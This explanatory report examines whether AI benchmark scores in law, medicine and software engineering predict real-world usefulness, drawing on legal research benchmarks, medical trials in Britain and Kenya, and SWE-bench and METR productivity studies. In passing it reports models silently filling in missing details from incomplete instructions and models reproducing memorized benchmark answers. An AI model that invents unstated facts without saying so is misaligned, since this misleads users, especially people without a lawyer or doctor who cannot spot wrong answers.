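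Charlotin's figures for 2026 have fallen from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better models and tools. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students in summer jobs said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people are using AI and courts are finding fewer errors, the number of errors per filing has probably fallen.

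However, the latest quarters may be incomplete. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin has apparently kept finding older decisions, and he may find more from recent months too. Judges may also have become less likely to comment on fake citations now that they are no longer a novelty.

### A test of legal research

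*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to a lawyer's work than the bar exam is. It has 413 questions by practising American lawyers, each of which took about four hours to write and check. The model can search the web and a database of court decisions, read what it finds and work for up to three hours.

In one of the published questions, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The compressors fail after four months, and the manufacturer, which had promised repairs, goes bankrupt. The lease requires the haulage company to keep paying whatever happens. The task is to determine whether the haulage company can stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the faulty trailers.

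The lawyers who wrote each question also listed what a correct answer must contain, such as a particular statute or conclusion. These lists average 9.4 criteria, each worth one to three points. Drozdov and colleagues mainly use all-pass grading, in which an answer counts only if it meets every criterion and its citations lead to real sources that match their descriptions in the answer. They also report a weighted score, which gives partial credit for each criterion.

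Claude Opus 4.8 did best of 13 models. It earned 85.4% of the available points but gave fully correct answers to only 42.9% of the questions. On the question about the trailers, it cited eight genuine sources but failed because it missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion on that question but failed because it cited no sources.

The two measures can also rank models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 85.6% in partial credit, slightly more than Opus, but had fewer fully correct answers, at 38.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro earned more partial credit than MiniMax-M3 (80.9% to 80.1%) but had fewer fully correct answers (23.2% to 29.8%). A law firm that chose a model by its average partial credit could therefore get one that more often leaves something out.

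A bar exam score would have been a poor guide to performance on this test, because models did badly when they had to rely on what they already knew. Without its search tools, Opus was fully correct on 8.7% of the questions. Using the tools more did not guarantee better results. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question, compared with 29 for Opus, and got 15.5% of the questions fully right.

Results also depended on the type of law and question. The average share of fully correct answers across all 13 models was 44.2% in health law and 14.9% in family law. It was 20.4% on questions that required reconciling multiple or conflicting sources, compared with 29.9% on the rest. A single average can therefore mislead a family lawyer even about the kind of research the benchmark covers.

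Vals AI, which made the benchmark, sells evaluations of AI models, so it benefits when buyers think more testing is needed. It has published its software and five sample questions but keeps the rest of the questions private to prevent contamination. A language model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. In a trial on 45 answers, its grades matched the majority view of three lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other, and they were slightly too strict.

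The 13 models came out between February and June 2026, so 42.9% does not measure the best models available at the end of the year. Drozdov and colleagues give no human baseline. Lawyers working alone for three hours would miss some criteria too, and without their score we cannot say whether a typical lawyer's first draft would score above or below 42.9%.

### How 85% of the points becomes 43% of the answers

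The gap between the two scores is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model meets each criterion with probability *p*, and that its errors are independent, so that missing one criterion makes it no more likely to miss another. The chance of meeting all *n* criteria is then *pⁿ*. If we treat the weighted score as the chance of meeting each criterion, nine criteria give

0.854⁹ ≈ 0.24.

The model would then be fully correct on about 24% of the questions. Opus scored 42.9%, even though some answers that met every criterion failed because of a bad citation.

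One reason is that the lists of criteria vary in length. If half the questions had four criteria and half had fourteen, the average would still be nine, but the expected share of fully correct answers would rise to about 32%, because short lists are much easier to complete. Across all models, 41.8% of answers were fully correct when the list had six criteria or fewer, compared with 15.2% when it had thirteen or more.

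The rest of the difference probably arises because errors cluster in particular questions. A model that overlooks the governing statute may fail several criteria at once, but meet every criterion on an easier question. The 13 models also tended to pass and fail the same questions, which suggests that some questions were hard for all of them.

Because the errors cluster, fewer answers are faulty than if errors were independent, but each faulty answer has more errors. With 42.9% of answers fully correct and a total score of 85.4%, the other answers must have earned about 74% of their points on average. Many of the omissions were serious, since about 41% of failures across all the models involved a criterion worth three points, the weight given to the central legal conclusion.

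A model with independent errors would need to meet each criterion 98.8% of the time to answer 90% of nine-criterion questions fully correctly (0.988⁹ ≈ 0.90). A lawyer would still have to check every answer from a model with a weighted score of 85%, even though that score might look nearly good enough for practical use.

All-pass grading can also make a model look less useful than it is. A lawyer who receives an answer with eight of nine required points may need only a few minutes to add the last one, if they can see what is missing. The weighted score better reflects how much of a draft is usable, while the all-pass score shows how often someone could rely on the answer without checking it, which people without a lawyer are more likely to need to do.

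### Questions that a lawyer has already tidied

Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks leave out a large part of a lawyer's job. A client arrives with a long story, much of it irrelevant, and the lawyer works out which facts matter and what the legal question is. In benchmark questions, that work is already done. The question about the trailers, for example, labels the parties "Client", "Manufacturer" and "Lessor" and quotes the relevant clause of the lease.

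People who represent themselves often omit important information from their filings or bury it in a long narrative, according to a survey of federal judges and court clerks cited by Lou and Shin. In another study they cite, retired judges rated claims written by members of the public below claims that lawyers had drafted from the same facts, although there were exceptions in both directions. A model that receives an incomplete account may guess the rest. In one general test of incomplete instructions, models filled in missing details without saying so 41.1% of the time.

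Lou and Shin also ran a small experiment with 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams. In one version, they added a typo every two, three or four words. In another, they put sentences about beautiful scenery around the question, and in a third, they put them between the question's sentences. The three models generally became less accurate, and their ranking changed.

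This is weak evidence about current models. All three were small OpenAI models, already old by 2026, and with only 100 questions, small changes in rank could be due to chance. The experiment also differed from real legal work. Few people mistype every other word, and an irrelevant detail about a dispute is harder to ignore than a description of a sunset. The models also couldn't ask questions, which a lawyer would do when a client's story has gaps.

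The argument is stronger than the experiment. Lawyers can turn a client's story into a clear question before they use a model, so for them a benchmark score may be a reasonable guide to the model's performance. It is a poorer guide for a tenant facing eviction without a lawyer. Lou and Shin note that 98% of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer in 2013. The tenant is also less likely to recognise a wrong answer. Patients who describe their own symptoms to a chatbot face a similar difficulty.

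Lou and Shin also suggest that models with better benchmark scores could widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without, because the gains go mainly to those who can ask a clear question. That remains a conjecture. Testing it would require giving several generations of models the same legal problems twice, once in a lawyer's words and once in the words of the people facing the problems.

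## Medical exams and the care of patients

By 2026, leading language models correctly answered 90% to 97% of questions written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. These scores raised hopes that chatbots could advise patients and doctors. Models have since done well on the records of real emergency patients. But in a British trial, people who consulted a chatbot about symptoms chose the right care no more often than people who didn't. In Kenya, an AI assistant improved clinicians' decisions, but a randomised trial did not establish that it helped their patients recover.

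### Watson: from a quiz show to cancer hospitals

In 2011 IBM's computer system Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Its software generated many possible responses and weighed the evidence for each. According to Current Analysis' *IBM Sells Watson Health* (2022), IBM believed it could develop this software to help doctors diagnose cancer and choose the best treatment for each patient, and it partnered with several leading American cancer centres.

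MD Anderson in Houston spent more than three years and $60 million on its Watson project before giving up, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an article in Scientific American by the medical news site STAT. Lynda Chin, who had led the project, said that teaching a machine to read a medical record was "a lot harder than anyone thought", because records are full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. Advisory Board (2021) adds that Watson did not work well with the hospital's newly updated records system.

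IBM also sold a related product, Watson for Oncology, to hospitals around the world. Its recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, who entered the treatments they preferred for each kind of patient. When doctors elsewhere compared these recommendations with their own, the two matched in about 33% of cases in a Danish study and in up to 96% for some cancers in other countries. Even perfect agreement would only have meant that Watson could repeat what doctors already did. IBM had run no clinical trials of the product when STAT investigated. IBM later dropped the product, and in 2022 it sold its health business.

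Watson failed commercially, contrary to the forecast, but nobody measured its effect on patients. It is also weak evidence about whether skill at answering questions carries over to medicine, because its treatment advice came from the New York doctors' preferences, not from the method it used to win the quiz.

### Licensing questions and three kinds of work

The usual medical benchmark for language models is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A typical question describes a patient's age, symptoms and test results, then asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The pass mark is about 60%. Google researchers reported a score of 67.6% at the end of 2022 and 86.5% a few months later. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered 97.4% of 500 such questions correctly, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical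 AI in some assessments*.

Contamination may account for some of the rise. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 49 failed to address contamination.

Few people made a precise forecast from these scores, but many acted as if they had one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites proposals to make chatbots a "new front door" to health care, and a survey in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month.

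Medical uses of a language model fall into three task types:

| Task | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a written case | An account that a clinician has put together | The right diagnosis or plan |
| Advising a clinician | The clinician's notes or question | Better decisions by the clinician, and healthier patients |
| Advising a patient | Whatever the patient thinks to mention | The patient seeks the right care |

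A licensing question is a very tidy written case. Using scores on such questions to forecast how well a model will give either kind of advice assumes that the model will get the facts it needs and that someone will use its answer well.

### Written cases from real hospitals

A MedQA question contains every fact needed to answer it, whereas a hospital doctor has to decide which facts to collect. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager et al., 2024) tested whether models could do the doctor's task, using the records of 2,400 real patients who had one of four common abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. The models read each patient's history and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. They diagnosed patients significantly less accurately than doctors did. They also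 failed to follow guidelines and misread laboratory results, and their diagnoses changed with the order in which they received information. All were open models based on Llama 2, which was well behind the best models of its day.

OpenAI's o1, a later reasoning model, did much better on hospital records. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) first tested an early version of o1 on several sets of written cases. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78.3% of the time.

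They then used the records of 79 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. The model and two attending (fully qualified) physicians each suggested diagnoses from what the record contained at each of three stages of the visit. Two other physicians graded the suggestions without knowing their source. For more than 80% of the suggestions, they said they could not tell whether the source was a person or a machine. The table gives the share of cases with an exact or very close diagnosis.

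| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was not working, but the model correctly pointed to the patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart.

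The sample was small. At admission, o1 led the first physician by only three patients, and two physicians cannot represent the whole profession. The version published in *Science* in April 2026 covers 76 patients and has similar results. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives its figures as 67% for the model and 55% for physicians.

For o1, good results on written teaching cases did forecast good results on real records. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study, draws the same conclusion in an interview with Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* But he says this "does not mean that just deploying it makes a difference in patient care". Emergency doctors mostly decide who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and whom to admit, and the comparison did not test those decisions.

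The model also had help from clinicians. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that even the brief triage notes were a professional's account of the patient, not the patient's own.

Better models explain only part of the difference between Hager's results and these, because the tasks differed too. Hager's models had to request each test, while o1 was given what the hospital had already collected. Models may still be weak at choosing what to look for. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases. The models did worst at differential diagnosis, or listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and better at naming the final diagnosis.

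### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Bean and colleagues tested advice to patients between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might point to.

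Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

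| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People without a model | a little under half | about the same as people with a model |

People did worse at naming a relevant condition with a chatbot than with their usual methods, and the difference was statistically significant. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded a little under half the time. None of the three chatbots made a statistically significant difference to how often people chose the right care. Across all groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

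The scoring probably exaggerates the gap in the first column. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that lists six possibilities has a better chance of including a right one. The gap is smaller in the second column, which doesn't have this problem because everyone had to choose one level of care.

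Part of the shortfall came from the models rather than the users. Even when given the full scenario, models that would typically pass the exam chose the wrong level of care more than four times in ten. Listing the diseases that cause a headache is a different skill from judging whether to call an ambulance, and the choice of care matters more to the patient.

### Where the information was lost

The conversations show two drops in accuracy between the model's knowledge and the participant's answer. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When they had to rely on what a participant told them, they did so in 66% to 73% of conversations. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. The second drop was larger, and about half of the participants whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition left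 it out of their answers.

The first loss came partly from what users left out of their messages. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user added symptoms later. One user with the gallstones scenario did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Small omissions could change the advice completely. Two people with the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one of them mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a sign of bleeding around the brain and something a doctor would have asked about. The model told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

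The second loss arose because users had to choose among the model's suggestions. A chatbot mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were right. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were right, which is barely better than choosing from the suggestions at random. Some users judged by tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

These losses need different remedies. A model that asks better questions would reduce the first loss, but it would still have to make clear which suggestion matters most and what to do about it.

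### Exam questions and simulated patients as forecasts

Bean and colleagues checked whether medical exam questions could have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios and compared each model's score on a topic with its users' success rate in the matching scenario. The exam scores were nearly always higher than the success rates and had little relation to them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

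The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, which developers use because they cost far less than recruiting people. GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, both well above the human results.

The simulation was also poor at showing which scenarios would be difficult. If it had predicted the differences between scenarios perfectly, a line through the two sets of results would have had a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the choice of care, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, which means almost no relation. The simulated patients behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or none did.

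In these comparisons, some topics had so few exam questions (six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain) that chance could hide a modest relation. The trial included only three models, too few to test whether exam scores predict which chatbot will help patients most. It does show that a high score did not guarantee that people would do well with the model.

All three models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model like o1. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users will benefit. The participants were also acting, using a written description of their symptoms. Someone with a real headache knows how it began without looking it up, and has a stronger reason to keep asking questions. But pain and fear might also make that person explain less clearly, and we don't know which effect is larger.

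Rebecca Payne, a family doctor who worked on the trial, says in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports her claim for the chatbots it tested, but it cannot establish whether the claim is true of models released two years later.

Newer evidence on whether models detect missing information comes mostly from simulations. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the patient's history shrank from complete to 20% complete, the share of cases in which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. This is consistent with the British conversations, although the British trial also gives reason for caution about simulated patients.

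### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Doctors can also fail to make use of good advice. In an earlier study whose results Brodeur and colleagues reuse, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on six written cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, and doctors who could not scored 74%.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, designed a tool called AI Consult that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they type, so they don't have to ask for its advice. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The tool shows a green mark if all seems well, a yellow one for advice clinicians may ignore, and a red warning they must read before they continue. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day".

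*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. Some of the improvement may come from fuller notes, because the reviewers saw only what clinicians had written and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model.

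In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later trial in the same network. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. These raw rates are a little misleading because the two groups drew their patients from the 16 clinics in different proportions. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

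The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, though the tool may still have a small one. Failures were rare in both groups, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so the tool had little room to improve results. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays would require a trial of more than 100,000 patients, about as many as the Swedish breast-screening trial had.

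Clinicians' decisions did improve. Experts reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high in the AI group. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, reports this result, although the trial's main outcome was treatment failure.

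As in the British trial, clinicians left much good advice unused. Of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings, experts rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Clinicians didn't reliably filter out bad advice either. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a separate safety study at Kenyan clinics in which the model made a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians followed it at least partly in 59% of those visits. Reviewers found no patient who had been harmed as a result.

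### General models and specialised medical tools

Many doctors look things up in AI tools built for medicine. The company behind one of them, OpenEvidence, estimates that 40% of American physicians use it. A hospital that has to choose between such a tool and a general model needs a ranking forecast. Vishwanath and colleagues tested one in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They compared two specialised tools with three general models on 500 MedQA questions and on 500 items from HealthBench, which scores answers by how well they agree with expert clinicians. TechTarget gives the results:

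| | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

The third test used 100 questions based on ones physicians had asked language models in their work. Twelve clinicians compared the answers without knowing which system had written them, and again preferred the general models. The specialised tools did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search.

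The exam ranking thus correctly predicted which group would do better on clinicians' own questions. But it could easily have been wrong, because Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three MedQA questions out of 500. On HealthBench, the same two systems were more than 14 points apart. MedQA is close to saturation, so it no longer clearly separates good systems.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the makers of both specialised tools objected to the study. OpenEvidence said the general models had probably seen the benchmark questions in training, a concern the study's peer reviewers had also raised. It also accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, which they deny. Contamination cannot explain the result on the physicians' questions, but writing style might. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, said that general models write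 more fluently, which would help them in such a comparison. A later study found OpenEvidence ahead, but OpenEvidence helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

These comparisons measured whether clinicians liked an answer, and none of them followed patients. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

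### What trials of newer systems have covered

Trials take so long that the models they test are out of date by the time the results appear. The British and Kenyan trials came out in 2026, but both tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in 2024. Trials are also scarce. Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Atman Labs, cite a review of 4,609 studies of medical language models up to late 2025, of which only 19 were randomised trials that followed real care as it happened.

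Some newer studies put a model in contact with patients but leave out the hardest cases. In one study of an autonomous primary care system, the system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of visits where its confidence met a threshold. In the cases below the threshold, agreement was 87.0%. The Google eye program's accuracy figure was similarly limited to readable photographs.

Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, had matched or beaten primary care doctors on most measures in consultations with actors. It then took the histories of 100 real patients before their urgent care appointments. Staff had already ruled out emergencies, each patient had a single complaint, and a physician watched every conversation and could stop it. These precautions were sensible for a first study, but because of them the study provides little evidence about how AMIE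 would handle a patient who doesn't realise that a headache is an emergency.

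## Coding benchmarks and software work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model receives a bug report and must change the project's code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. Scores rose from 33% at the benchmark's release in August 2024 to 81% in February 2026, when OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped using it. In early 2025, a randomised trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers and outside experts had forecast a speed-up. Newer tools probably save programmers time, but researchers have struggled to measure how much.

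### A bug report, a code change and hidden tests

The problems come from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On GitHub, a website that hosts many such projects, a user describes a fault or a missing feature in an "issue". A programmer then submits a proposed change, called a pull request. The project's maintainers review it and decide whether to merge it into the software.

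The original SWE-bench (2023) uses issues that people had already fixed in 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure. The model gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and edits the code. The edited code must then pass every test in two sets. Tests in the first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the model has resolved the issue. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the human fix, so they check that the model has not broken anything else.

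In one problem, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashes when a user enters (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that formula and checks the result, so any repair that makes the function work will pass. Other problems are less fair. One issue describes a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, that ignores one of its settings. To pass, a model has to add a warning in the exact words that the project's developers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see.

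OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original problems, with three checking each one. It discarded every problem that any of the three considered seriously flawed, which removed 68.3% of them, and chose the 500 "Verified" problems from the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original set. The developers estimated that someone who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 problems and more than an hour for only 45.

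The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, also had a large effect on scores. On an easier selection of SWE-bench problems, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with one harness and 28.3% with another.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the score

By early 2025, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the Verified problems, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The top score was 74.9% in August 2025 and rose only to 80.9% over the next six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the models or in the benchmark.

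Software engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests failed any solution without a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not describe. One set of tests came from a pull request that had fixed three issues, but the model was given only one of them.

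About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best models were already close to that. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and fix for one problem from its identification number alone. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment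 from the original code word for word.

These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 33%, because the early, low-scoring models may have had the same advantage. The problems were public from the start, and OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen them.

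OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but later retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. If so, at least ten of the 80 percentage points came from broken problems. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which makes scores too high.

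### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

A SWE-bench score measures what a model can do alone, but many employers want to know how much time the model will save their programmers. METR ran a trial to measure this, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already contributed to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years.

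Each programmer listed real issues and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each issue. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were free to work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help. They recorded their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested.

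Becker and colleagues calculated the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

so −50% means that AI halved the time and +100% means that it doubled it. They also asked experts in economics and machine learning to forecast the result.

| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
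| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

If a job takes two hours without AI, the programmers' forecast implies that it would take about 91 minutes with AI, while the measured result implies about 143. In a later update, METR (2026) gave a margin of error from 2% to 39% slower. The slowdown may therefore have been slight, but the result is far from any of the forecasts.

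The forecasters relied on more than SWE-bench. Earlier experiments had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, though on artificial tasks such as writing a very basic web server. But benchmark scores also influenced expectations. METR says the slowdown was surprising partly because models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, in which programmers worked on demanding projects they knew very well. A programmer with five years on a project may know at once which file to change, so a model is less likely to save as much time as the programmer spends instructing it and checking its work. Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not show AI to be useless in other software work, and said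 that better models might soon speed up even these programmers.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run programs over many steps without constant instructions. The 57 participants, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

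METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruitment harder. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore left out many of the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time.

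The measurements also had problems. Some participants gave an agent one task and worked on another while they waited, so they could not easily say how long either had taken. Some did not finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

METR concludes that AI tools probably saved these programmers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside attempt to adjust for the missing people and tasks, estimated a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

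People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast but 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question about value. The two gains can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon without getting any closer to a result.

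There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Programmers in the first trial believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

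### Changes that pass the tests and fail review

METR also investigated whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified could resolve 60% of the issues in a real project. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they would any pull request, and METR did not tell them who had written each one.

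Such decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human fixes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% received a score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 points below the test scores, with a margin of error of about five points, compared with 35 points below before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for their strictness with human work.

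The maintainers gave several kinds of reason for rejecting changes that had passed:

- the code was too long, badly written or did not follow the project's conventions;
- it broke another part of the software that the tests did not cover;
- it did not properly fix the fault that the issue described.

The hidden tests also cannot show whether a change includes documentation or new tests, which help other people maintain the code later. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the models to write any, so normal review would be stricter about them.

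The test scores also failed to reflect differences in code quality between models. GPT-5 had 61 changes that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially worse than the Claude models' code.

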